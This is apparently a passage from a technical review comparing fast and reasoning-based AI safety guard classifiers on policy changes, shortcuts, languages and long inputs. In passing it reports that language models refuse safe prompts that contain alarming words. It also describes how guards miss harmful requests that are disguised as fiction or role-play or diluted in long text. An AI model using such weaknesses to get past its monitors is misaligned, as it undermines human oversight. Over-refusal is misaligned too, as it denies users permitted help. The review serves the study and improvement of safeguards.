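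### Replacing written steps with internal states

A guard's written reasoning R comes entirely from the message X it is judging. As Na points out, R therefore can't add any information about the correct label Y beyond what X already contains, so I(Y; R | X) = 0. But writing the reasoning involves extra passes through the model's layers, which can make the label easier to compute. Latent reasoning is meant to keep some of those passes.

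Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, built a guard called CoLaGuard in this way, using GuardReasoner's training data. They first trained a Llama model to write out its reasoning and then give its labels. They then removed the reasoning one step at a time, much as Deng and colleagues had removed the intermediate steps from long multiplication.

Suppose the reasoning about a request has three steps:

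1. The user wants to open a locked car.
2. The user says that the car belongs to a neighbour who is away.
3. Helping could therefore mean helping with a theft.

In the first stage, the researchers replace step 1 with a latent step, where the model writes no text and instead receives its own internal state from the previous position as the next input. The model still has to write steps 2 and 3 and the labels. In the second stage, a latent step also replaces step 2, and so on, up to six latent steps. A last stage deletes any text that remains from longer arguments.

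The latent steps have no target outputs of their own. Training adjusts them only by how well they help the model predict the remaining text and the labels, so the first latent step need not represent the thought it replaced.

Feeding internal states back in causes a technical problem, because a language model has learned to take words as its input, and its internal states look quite different from the vectors that represent words. CoLaGuard therefore uses a mixture:

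input = α × previous internal state + (1 − α) × expected next word

The "expected next word" is the probability-weighted average of the vectors for the model's likely next words. Sai and colleagues lowered α gradually from 1 to 0.6. A version that used only the internal state averaged 81.8 on their ten tests, compared with 83.8 for the mixture.

CoLaGuard's score of 83.8 is within a hundredth of a point of GuardReasoner's, and it took 0.34 seconds per verdict, compared with 4.4 for GuardReasoner. Llama Guard 3, which gives only a label, took 0.11 seconds and scored 75.6, but it was trained on different data, so its lower score is weak evidence about the effect of latent reasoning.

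Sai and colleagues tested whether the latent steps matter by running the finished 8B guard with fewer of them. It scored 80.9 with no latent steps, 82.3 with two, 82.4 with four and 83.8 with all six. The steps clearly matter to this guard, but the 2.9-point loss without them is open to the same objection as DT-Guard's 2.8-point loss, because the guard was trained with six steps and was never trained to answer without any. The study did not include a version trained from the start to give only labels.

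RealGuard does include that control in the last two rows of its table. Latent reasoning beat label-only training by 1.2 points at 1B, 1.4 at 3B and 2.1 at 8B. The largest gains were again in recognizing refusals, at 2.6 to 3.0 points. On harmful requests and replies together, the gain was about half a point for the two smaller models and 1.7 points for the largest.

RealGuard's training replaces reasoning with latent steps one task at a time, first for harmful requests, then refusals, then harmful replies. After each latent step, the guard estimates the probability that the reasoning is finished, and it gives its labels once this exceeds 0.7 or after six steps. The 8B guard needed only 1.6 steps on average, and a verdict took 57 milliseconds, compared with 68 for the label-only version. So few steps can't hold much of a step-by-step argument, and it is surprising that they helped at all.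 The staged training may have contributed, since going straight to latent reasoning lowered the 8B score from 85.0 to 84.0.

Other designs assign roles to the latent steps. *LPG* (2026), for example, uses one latent stage for the user's intent and another for whether the request violates the policy.

### Learning to compare two readings

ARBITER, the guard model by Islam and colleagues, writes out arguments for both sides before it deliberates. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, by the same three researchers, describes its successor, LR-Guard, which is meant to do the same reasoning without writing it out.

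LR-Guard adds 32 artificial words, or slots, to the end of every prompt. Eight are for the safe reading, eight for the unsafe reading and sixteen for the deliberation. Training adjusts the vectors that represent these slots, and the trained vectors are the same for every prompt. The internal state that the model computes at each slot still varies with the prompt, because each slot can draw on the prompt and on the slots before it. LR-Guard processes all 32 slots in a single pass, whereas CoLaGuard has to finish each latent step before starting the next.

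To give the slots their roles, the researchers use ARBITER as a teacher. For each training prompt, they summarize ARBITER's internal states over each of its three written passages as a single vector. They summarize the student's states over the matching slots in the same way, and train the student to make the two vectors point in the same direction:

alignment loss = Σ (1 − cos(teacher's vector, student's vector))

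The sum has one term each for the safe reading, the unsafe reading and the deliberation. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so perfect agreement gives a loss of zero. The student also learns to match the probabilities that ARBITER gives to "safe" and "unsafe", to predict the correct label, and to produce internal states from which a second component can reconstruct ARBITER's written reasoning.

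When ARBITER is wrong, the researchers leave out its deliberation and label and reduce the weight on its two readings to a quarter. They reason that a teacher can describe both sides fairly and still choose the wrong one.

One experiment tested whether the slots affect the verdict. The researchers copied the internal states at all 32 slots from one prompt into the guard's processing of another prompt of similar length. The guard generally became less confident in the correct answer when the two prompts had opposite labels, and more confident on average when they had the same label. So the slots carry information that the guard uses, but because the experiment swapped them all together, it can't show that the "safe" slots hold anything like a case for safety.

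When prompts were processed one at a time, LR-Guard took 0.5 seconds to give its full output and ARBITER took 9.8. LR-Guard's full output includes the phrases that make a prompt unsafe. When stopped at their first statement of "safe" or "unsafe", the guards took 0.07 and 9.4 seconds. In batches of fifty, LR-Guard took 61 milliseconds per prompt to give its full output. Islam and colleagues had timed a version of ARBITER without reasoning at 67 milliseconds, so the slots seem to add hardly any delay.

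### How student and teacher do on other sources

As with ARBITER, the researchers trained a separate student on each of three datasets (AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat) and tested it on all three. Each score is an average over three training runs, and scores on the dataset the student was trained on are in bold.

| Trained on | Guard | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
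| AEGIS 2.0 | ARBITER (teacher) | **87.2** | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| | LR-Guard (student) | **88.0** | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | ARBITER (teacher) | 81.9 | **89.1** | 68.0 |
| | LR-Guard (student) | 82.3 | **88.9** | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | ARBITER (teacher) | 78.9 | 73.4 | **82.3** |
| | LR-Guard (student) | 79.4 | 73.8 | **83.7** |

On unfamiliar sources, the student and teacher never differed by more than 1.5 points, and the average difference was almost zero. The student scored higher in four of six comparisons, but that count makes it look slightly better than it is. Three of those four leads were within or barely above the normal variation between training runs, while both differences in the teacher's favor were clearly larger than that variation.

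The student's two losses, both after training on AEGIS 2.0, came from flagging harmless content rather than missing harmful content. In the one run reported in detail, the student missed 14% of the harmful ToxicChat prompts, compared with 22% for its teacher, but it flagged more of the harmless ones. The same was true on WildGuardMix. Soar had the opposite problem, and DT-Guard seems to have had it too when it trained on full reasoning.

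The choice of training data mattered far more than the form of the reasoning. On ToxicChat, the student trained on ToxicChat data scored 83.7, and the other two students scored 69.3 and 70.4. Across six comparisons of this kind, students trained on a different source scored an average of 10.5 points lower. The teachers' scores fell by almost as much, 9.9 points, so writing out their reasoning did little to prevent the drop.

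Part of this gap probably reflects different standards for what counts as harmful. On AEGIS 2.0, the student trained on WildGuardMix flagged 40% of the harmless prompts and missed 6% of the harmful ones, while the student trained on ToxicChat flagged 12% and missed 28%. Their teachers had similar error rates, at 38% and 8% for WildGuardMix and 13% and 26% for ToxicChat, so each student had learned its teacher's tendency to flag harmless prompts or miss harmful ones, along with its accuracy.

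The teacher's reasoning may also have helped little to begin with. On unfamiliar sources, the teacher and the student both averaged only about a point more than the label-only version of ARBITER, and the label-only version did slightly better than either with two of the three training sets.

ARBITER's labels don't always follow from its deliberation. Two people checked 200 of its outputs on AEGIS 2.0 and found that the deliberation reached the correct conclusion in about 80% of cases and that the final label disagreed with the deliberation in about 15%. Judging by the error rates for the whole test, the labels are right about 86% of the time. ARBITER evidently gets part of its verdict directly from the prompt, and a student model can learn that part without learning anything to replace the reasoning.

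We can divide CoLaGuard's results in a similar way. Its training data came from WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which also supply five of its ten tests. Another four tests come from HarmBench, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. The table leaves out the tenth, SafeRLHF. Its status is unclear, and the two guards differ on it by less than half a point.

| Guard | Training sources (5 tests) | Other sources (4 tests) |
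|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-3B | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| CoLaGuard-3B | 83.5 | 87.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 84.8 | 85.9 |
| CoLaGuard-8B | 84.4 | 86.3 |

CoLaGuard compared better with guards that write out their reasoning on unfamiliar sources than on familiar ones, although the difference at 8B is tiny. We would expect the opposite if replacing written reasoning made a guard brittle. About half of the 3B guard's gain comes from the HarmBench prompts, where flagging more can only help. CoLaGuard also had seven more passes through the training data than its starting model, but RealGuard's controls suggest that extra training alone does little, since further training with written reasoning changed GuardReasoner's score by less than half a point.

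The main evidence on the other side comes from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that mostly disguise a harmful request, for instance as fiction or role-play. Sai and colleagues did not run this test, but Liu, Li and colleagues tested CoLaGuard, GuardReasoner and their own guard on 2,210 of the prompts. The last row gives results from a separate evaluation by LR-Guard's developers.

| Guard with latent reasoning | F1 | Guard with written reasoning | F1 |
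|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard-8B | 88.5 | GuardReasoner-8B | 96.6 |
| RealGuard-1B | 91.8 | GuardReasoner-1B | 95.5 |
| RealGuard-3B | 97.5 | GuardReasoner-3B | 97.2 |
| RealGuard-8B | 95.7 | GuardReasoner-8B | 96.6 |
| LR-Guard (8B) | 97.9 | ARBITER (8B) | 97.6 |

CoLaGuard lost eight points on disguised requests, more than on any of its own tests. Classifying these requests correctly depends on inferring what the user really wants, so we would expect a loss here if six latent steps had failed to replace the written reasoning. Latent reasoning doesn't seem to make the loss unavoidable, because RealGuard-3B and LR-Guard lost nothing. The result also shows that two guards with matching averages over ten tests can still differ sharply on an eleventh. A rival team reported the CoLaGuard result, and nobody has yet explained it.

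WildJailbreak is also closer to the guards' training data than it looks. Many of the researchers who created it also created WildGuardMix, which was LR-Guard's training set in this test and a source of training data for all the other guards in the table.

### Correct labels and well-known harms

These students' training drew on correct labels as well as their teachers' reasoning. CoLaGuard, RealGuard and LR-Guard all trained on labels from public datasets. DT-Guard's developers used such labels to find GLM-5.1's mistakes and sent many of the disagreements to human experts. LR-Guard's training also requires the correct label to determine how much to rely on the teacher for each prompt. When one of these students beats its teacher, the labels may be the reason.

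This matters to a developer who wants to cover a new kind of harm quickly. The only labels available may be the verdicts of a reasoning model that has read the policy, so a student would have nothing to correct its teacher's mistakes. The Llama 2 judge that outperformed its own slow method also had no correct labels, but it compared the quality of chatbot replies, and none of the guards here trained on a teacher's outputs alone.

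A loss would also be hard to detect with these tests. If the benchmarks are as easy as Na suspects, a teacher hardly needs its reasoning, and a student can match it without having learned to reason. WildGuardMix covers fourteen categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and hate speech, and the results by category fit this suspicion. LR-Guard and ARBITER scored identically in nine of them, and both scored above 98 in six.

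The unfamiliar sources in these studies are usually other collections of the same well-known harms, with different wording and somewhat different standards. None of the studies left a whole category of harm out of the training data and then tested whether the student recognized it as well as the teacher did.

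## Can a fast classifier follow a rule that changes?

Most tests of guard models keep the rules fixed and vary the messages. But when a policy changes, the right verdict on the same message can flip. Skill at recognizing harmful messages doesn't help with this, because the guard has to check the message against the current rule.

### One deleted clause

Suppose the forum of an online game has three rules:

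1. Do not explain how to cheat in the game.
2. Do not insult other players.
3. Do not offer accounts for sale.

A user posts that deleting a certain file lets you see other players through smoke. The post breaks rule 1, so the forum should remove it. Later the game's makers switch off multiplayer. Cheating no longer hurts anyone, so the forum deletes rule 1, and the same post is now allowed.

A fast classifier that learned from posts labelled under the old rules will keep flagging cheating tips after the rules change to allow them. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier never sees the policy. It infers the policy from what the flagged examples have in common, so developers have to retrain the classifier when the policy changes. It computes f(post), so the same post always gets the same verdict. A guard that reads the policy along with the post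 computes f(post, policy), so its verdict can change when the policy does. However, the guard may have learned to flag cheating tips whatever the policy says.

Ordinary scoring can hide a classifier's failure to follow a policy change. When two policies require opposite verdicts on the same item, a classifier that ignores the policy still gets one right and scores 50%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests guards for images, gives credit only when a guard judges the same image correctly under both policies, so a classifier that ignores the policy would score zero.

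### Fast guards that read the policy

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models that read a policy and can answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as a ban on giving discounts, and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined these rules into 40,000 policies and generated conversations that obeyed or broke them. Their test, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and shares no rules with the training data.

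DynaGuard-8B scored an F1 of 73.1 on this test with reasoning and 72.5 without it. Qwen3-8B, the general model that Hoover and colleagues started from, scored 60.7. Guards with fixed harm categories scored far lower, with WildGuard at 20.9 and Llama Guard 3 at 13.1. A fast guard can therefore apply rules it has never seen, and skipping the reasoning lowered DynaGuard-8B's score by less than a point.

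Hoover and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on their policy data in two ways:

| Training | DynaBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Labels only | 75.9 | 53.2 |
| Labels and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 75.4 | 68.0 |

Training on labels alone was enough for new rules of the kind in DynaBench. The fuller training helped on WildGuard, whose safety examples were absent from this training data. But it also added a stage of reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the gain to reasoning.

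### When only the violated rule disappears

DynaBench tests rules that are new to the guard, but it doesn't take any away. *LPG* took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, which made the correct verdict "safe". In a separate experiment on another dataset, it changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict.

| Model | Switched to "safe" after the deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
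|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard-8B was the only specialized guard in the deletion experiment, and it did worst. It also lost the most from reordering, 7.4 points, but it was still more accurate than plain Qwen3-4B after the reordering, and its verdicts were more consistent across orders.

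The 64% for Qwen3-4B is misleading, because a model that called everything safe would score 100% on the deletion experiment. We can check how often each model flags anything. If a guard catches t violations and makes e errors in total, then

F1 = 2t / (2t + e)

Accuracy and F1 together determine how many violations a model caught. On a modified version of DynaBench, Qwen3-4B without thinking scored 63.1% for accuracy and 26.9 for F1, so it caught only about 37 violations in 543 conversations. DynaGuard-8B caught about 100, and Qwen3-4B with thinking caught about 117. Much of Qwen3-4B's apparent flexibility without thinking was probably just a tendency to flag few conversations.

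That doesn't explain the thinking version's 82%. By the same arithmetic, it flagged about 70 more conversations than DynaGuard-8B, yet it was much more likely to stop flagging when the rule was removed.

When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three models flagged almost nothing, so DynaGuard-8B wasn't just reacting to bad content either. It kept flagging only when other rules remained. It may have learned that a suspicious conversation next to a list of rules usually means a violation, without checking which rule applies. Some of its verdicts might have been right, if the annotations missed a second violation.

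### Did specialized training erode the ability?

*LPG* concludes that training on policies "eroded" DynaGuard's ability to reason about them, an ability that general models retain. The experiment can't establish this because it compares an 8B guard with a 4B general model, whereas Shiffrin and Schneider measured the same people before and after practice. The better of the two general-model results also came from a model that was thinking, while *LPG* classes DynaGuard as a guard that doesn't reason. The experiment lacks a control that tests Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard was trained from, in the same mode as DynaGuard.

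Hoover and colleagues' own before-and-after comparison suggests the opposite, since training raised the score on unseen rules by more than 12 points. Both findings can hold, because a guard can get better at spotting violations of new rules without learning to drop a verdict when a rule is removed. DynaGuard's training seems to have done little to teach this, because the developers generated each conversation to fit a particular policy. If the same conversation seldom appears under a policy that reverses its label, a guard can do well in training without making each verdict depend on a specific rule.

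In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) did train on such reversals. They took a message, edited the policy by adding an exemption or widening a rule, and relabeled the message under the edited policy. Their guard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, can answer at once (fast mode) or go through the rules one by one in writing (slow mode). They tested both modes on 500 cases where the relevant rule had been removed and 500 where a new rule banned something previously allowed.

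| Model | Rule removed, switched to "safe" | Rule added, switched to "unsafe" | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general model) | 73.8% | 38.0% | – |
| SingGuard, fast | 68.0% | 54.2% | 0.43 |
| SingGuard, slow | 72.2% | 57.0% | 7.28 |

The general model was far worse at enforcing added rules because it flags less, a tendency that helps when a rule is removed. If we looked only at removed rules, we might again conclude that specialized training had eroded something. Any test of changing rules therefore needs both additions and removals, but the deletion experiment in *LPG* tested only removals.

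The last two rows come from the same model, so they come closest here to measuring what a guard loses when it skips its reasoning. Fast mode scored 4.2 points lower than slow mode on removed rules and 2.8 points lower on added ones. On ordinary text benchmarks, where the rules don't change, it scored half a point lower on requests and 0.7 points higher on replies. Reasoning therefore seems to matter more when rules change, as we would expect from Anderson's theory of compiled rules. However, the differences on removed and added rules amount to only 21 and 14 cases, and even slow mode missed 43% of the newly banned messages.

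### How LPG ties verdicts to rules

*LPG* describes a guard designed to answer quickly while keeping the benefit of reasoning about policies. The guard starts from Qwen3-4B and differs from DynaGuard in three main ways.

Each of the guard's roughly 40,000 training examples comes with a newly drawn list of four to ten rules in random order. In 30% of cases, the list also includes one or two rules from a different dataset, with different wording. The guard therefore can't rely on a rule's position or on having seen the same list before.

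The guard outputs either "safe" or a verdict that includes the rule's number, such as "unsafe, policy 3", so a correct answer also requires finding the right item in the list.

The student model takes ten latent steps before its verdict, four for the user's intent and six for the policy. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote reasoning for the training examples after seeing the correct verdicts. The student learned to match the internal states of a teacher that writes this reasoning out, especially at the point where the verdict begins. Removing the training signal at that point lowered accuracy on one test by nearly 20 points. The student's latent states also had to contain enough information to reconstruct a short summary of each stage.

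The researchers varied the number of latent steps and tested each setting on the modified DynaBench, in which they had shuffled half of the policy lists and deleted the violated rule from 30% of the violating examples.

| Version of LPG | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No latent steps | 68.1% |
| Ten latent steps | 72.2% |
| Written reasoning | 73.1% |

The version without latent steps learned from the same data, so the comparison is fairer than removing the steps from a finished guard. Ten steps recovered about four-fifths of the benefit of written reasoning and took 0.87 seconds, roughly a fifth of the time written reasoning took. With more steps, the guard reached 73.5%. Across 543 conversations, ten steps fixed about 22 errors, and written reasoning would have fixed another five.

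LPG's lead over other guards is less certain. On this test, it beat DynaGuard-8B by 0.4 points, or two conversations. The modifications lowered LPG's accuracy by less than two points and that of DynaGuard-4B, which is the same size, by 12. LPG's accuracy may have fallen less partly because it flagged fewer conversations. The formula above implies that on the original DynaBench, LPG caught only about 110 violations, while DynaGuard-4B caught about 180.

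*LPG* also doesn't report its own guard's score on deleted rules separately. That score matters because the training may let the guard flag harmful-looking messages without checking the list of rules. Every harmful training example comes with a list that includes the rule it breaks. The training recipe has no harmful-looking messages whose rule is missing, like the forum post after the deletion.

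The researchers then tested LPG on three sources that it had not trained on. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 86.3 | 81.1 | 77.0 |
| LPG | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 80.9 | 87.8 |

The first two tests cover well-known harms, and the policy lists the researchers wrote for them always included the relevant rule. LPG's good scores on these tests show that it recognizes harm in new material, but are little evidence that it can follow a changed rule. PolicyGuardBench tests this more directly, because the classifier must judge whether an AI agent's actions on the web break a given policy. LPG scored less than a point above DynaGuard-4B on that benchmark and about ten points below GPT-4o.

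### A reasoning guard that takes the policy as input

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a message from a developer and writes out its reasoning before its verdict. It isn't designed to be fast, but the developer can change its rules by editing the policy. It comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses "multi-policy accuracy" to test whether a model can follow a rule that changes. The model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a message only if it judges the message correctly under every policy. This standard is strict enough that a model with 90% accuracy on each of seven policies would score only 48% if its errors were independent.

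OpenAI made the safeguard models by training its general gpt-oss models further. The table gives multi-policy accuracy before and after this training.

| Size | Before (gpt-oss) | After (gpt-oss-safeguard) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| 20 billion parameters | 32.1% | 43.6% |

OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, did best with 52.2%, while the general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. Specialized training raised the scores of the two gpt-oss models by 14 and 12 points, so it doesn't generally erode the ability to apply a policy. However, OpenAI ran the test on its own internal data, which may resemble the training data. The results also don't show whether verdicts change when someone edits a policy.

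OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says the model is too slow and costly to run on everything, and in its own products it runs smaller classifiers before Safety Reasoner.

A recent fast classifier supports the first concession. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 167,000 examples to score messages in 14 categories of harm without reading a policy. On the team's own test, it scored 88.8 on requests and 89.0 on replies. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models trailed by more than ten points, even though they received the same policy as a prompt. So did Shieldstral, a newer guard from Mistral AI. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Shieldstral takes a policy, a question and a post, and returns a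 score that the user compares with a threshold. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, it can receive a new policy without retraining.

Ovalle and colleagues tested all these models on the policy their classifier was trained on. They also removed about 16% of the items from public benchmarks because two language models both classified the original labels as conflicting with the Iris policy. This suggests that a classifier that had perfectly learned either the benchmarks' policy or the Iris policy would get about one item in six wrong under the other.

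Iris gives each category its own score, so an operator can drop a whole category without retraining Iris by ignoring that score. Adding an exception within a category is harder, because the score doesn't record which part of the rule the message broke.

### Harder changes to the rules

Comparisons from as late as November 2026 still use the October 2025 versions of gpt-oss-safeguard. One of them, *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested guards on policies from 20 categories excluded from the AdaGuard model's training. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.7 with little reasoning and 77.7 with a lot. Its scores also fell with more reasoning on the other five tests, so the cause may be a general fault, such as unfinished answers. DynaGuard-8B scored 79.6 without reasoning and 79.4 with it. AdaGuard scored 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 with it.

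These scores are weak evidence about whether a guard follows the rules it is given, because WildGuard, which has fixed categories, scored 77.5 on the same test. It scored 20.9 on DynaBench, where general knowledge of harm helps little. A guard could evidently do fairly well on the AdaGuard policies without relying much on them.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test that pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The rules in the first policy are independent of each other. The second adds exceptions that can excuse a violation and conditions that can make a permitted act a violation. The third has the same kinds of rules but expresses them through invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. To get a case right, a model has to list exactly the rules the conversation breaks, about six on average.

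| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Given the whole policy, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the second kind of policy right. It did much better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and gathered the relevant parts of the policy for it. So it could apply an exception but had trouble finding which exceptions affected which rules. Checking rules separately takes many more calls to the model, since these policies average 29 rules. DynaGuard-8B failed even with this help, which adds to the doubts about it, but again there was no test of the model it started from.

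Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning effort, giving partial credit for near misses. More reasoning hardly helped when the rules were independent, but it added 5.5 points when the policy had exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points when the concepts were invented. The bridge experts also had more trouble with changes to the deep structure of their game than with changes to its appearance. If the same holds for guard models, a fast classifier that copies a reasoning model's verdicts could cope with a reworded rule and still fail when an amendment changes how the rules interact.

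## How do fast classifiers fare on inputs unlike their training data?

A guard with the right rules can still fail when messages differ from its training data, such as when users raise new subjects, write in other languages or paste in long documents. Reasoning guards face the same changes, so a fast classifier's errors on new inputs don't all come from answering quickly.

### How a classifier learns a shortcut

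*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions. A harm classifier that learns a shortcut relies on a feature that accompanies the label in training but doesn't itself make a message harmful.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 messages, and "bomb" appears in 50 of them, 48 harmful and 2 harmless. A classifier that flags every message containing "bomb" is right about 96% of those 50. Its developers install it in a homework app, where students write about bombing a test or the bombing of Dresden. Only 3 of the next 50 messages containing "bomb" are harmful, so the same rule is right about 6% of them. Testing the classifier on messages from the original 1,000 would not have revealed this drop in accuracy.

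More training on the same data does little to correct this. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a shortcut fits most examples confidently, those examples leave little error to learn from. With the usual training loss, each example moves the classifier's score in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. A harmful message given a probability of 0.5 has a gap of 0.5, but one given 0.98 has a gap of only 0.02. Further training then teaches the classifier little about what else makes the 48 messages harmful, and it can memorize the two exceptions.

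*UNMASK* (2026) describes how to detect a shortcut by finding examples where the cue is present but the label contradicts it. If a classifier flags 40 of the app's 47 harmless messages about bombs, but hardly any harmless messages without the word "bomb", it is relying on that word. The training set had only two harmless messages about bombs, so this test requires collecting more.

XSTest includes safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" and a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *XSTest* (2023) found that several leading language models refused many of these prompts, and attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning too much sensitivity to particular words. Fast classifiers can avoid this problem. LR-Guard, which had not trained on XSTest, flagged only 4% of the safe prompts without writing out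 any reasoning, according to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*.

Shortcuts can also make a guard miss harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found one such shortcut in many published guards. It was usually stronger in the smaller versions, and suppressing a few internal components substantially reduced it.

### Newly written prompts

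*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten published guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

For some guards, the fall in accuracy is misleading. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the new ones are, so a guard that flags almost nothing scores much higher on the public set. Young also reports how many harmful prompts each guard caught overall, which is enough to estimate its catch rate in each set. The last two columns give these estimates as ranges because the totals don't show how each guard judged the 10 harmless new prompts.

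| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
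| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, yet it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. For the three strongest guards, the share of harmful prompts caught fell by roughly 30 to 60 points. Larger size didn't help guards catch harm. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 caught about twice as many of the new harmful prompts as the 8B version, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the 8B version.

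Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts were also meant to be hard, so they differ in difficulty as well as novelty. The study didn't compare any guard with and without reasoning.

Gaps in coverage are another possible cause. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guards across eight domains and found that each did better in some domains than in others. Newer models in a series covered more kinds of risk.

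### Other languages

For *Lost in Localization* (2025), Chua, Tan and colleagues wrote and collected 1,341 test messages in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. WildGuard's F1 was 86.1 on standard benchmarks but 47.3 on this test. DuoGuard, a multilingual guard, fell from 74.9 to 45.0.

Guards did worst in Tamil. The four language versions have the same content, so differences in subject can't explain this, though translation errors might contribute. The drop from the standard benchmarks is harder to interpret, since Chua and colleagues chose some of the messages because existing guards had misjudged them.

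Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest at 82.3, just ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard at 81.7. Qwen3Guard gives only labels, while gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing, so a guard evidently doesn't need written reasoning to handle these languages. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cautions that such guards depend heavily on machine translations of English data, and that independent tests of multilingual moderation are less reassuring. Reasoning doesn't remove the advantage of English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test in African languages, every family of models did best in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3.

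Training on more languages helps a lot. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on English and ten Indian languages, which scored 89.1 on English prompts and averaged 87.9 on prompts in the Indian languages. Developers may not need data in every language, because *CREST* (2025) reports a guard that did nearly as well in low-resource languages it hadn't trained on as in those it had.

### Long inputs and conversations

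In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short messages inside harmless Wikipedia text to make inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 13 guards, two of them at two levels of strictness. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful messages caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless messages judged correctly fell by only about one point. The table shows the share of harmful messages that some of the guards caught. PolyGuard-7B is a multilingual guard, unrelated to the Poly-Guard test.

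| Guard | Built to reason in writing? | 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Yes | 88% | 63% | 45% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B (NVIDIA) | Yes | 77% | 24% | 15% |
| PolyGuard-7B | No | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | No | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | No | 86% | 14% | 0% |

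gpt-oss-safeguard lost the least and reasons in writing, but it was also the largest guard. The other two reasoning guards in the table lost more than PolyGuard did. WildGuard's collapse is partly a formatting failure, since about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length contained no readable verdict.

Chen and colleagues then filled the inputs with copies of the harmful message instead of Wikipedia text. The average share caught fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with the Wikipedia text. Most of the loss therefore comes from diluting the harmful message rather than from lengthening the input. A language model gives each part of its input some weight when it produces a verdict. In six guards they examined, the weight on the harmful message fell three- to fivefold as the text around it grew.

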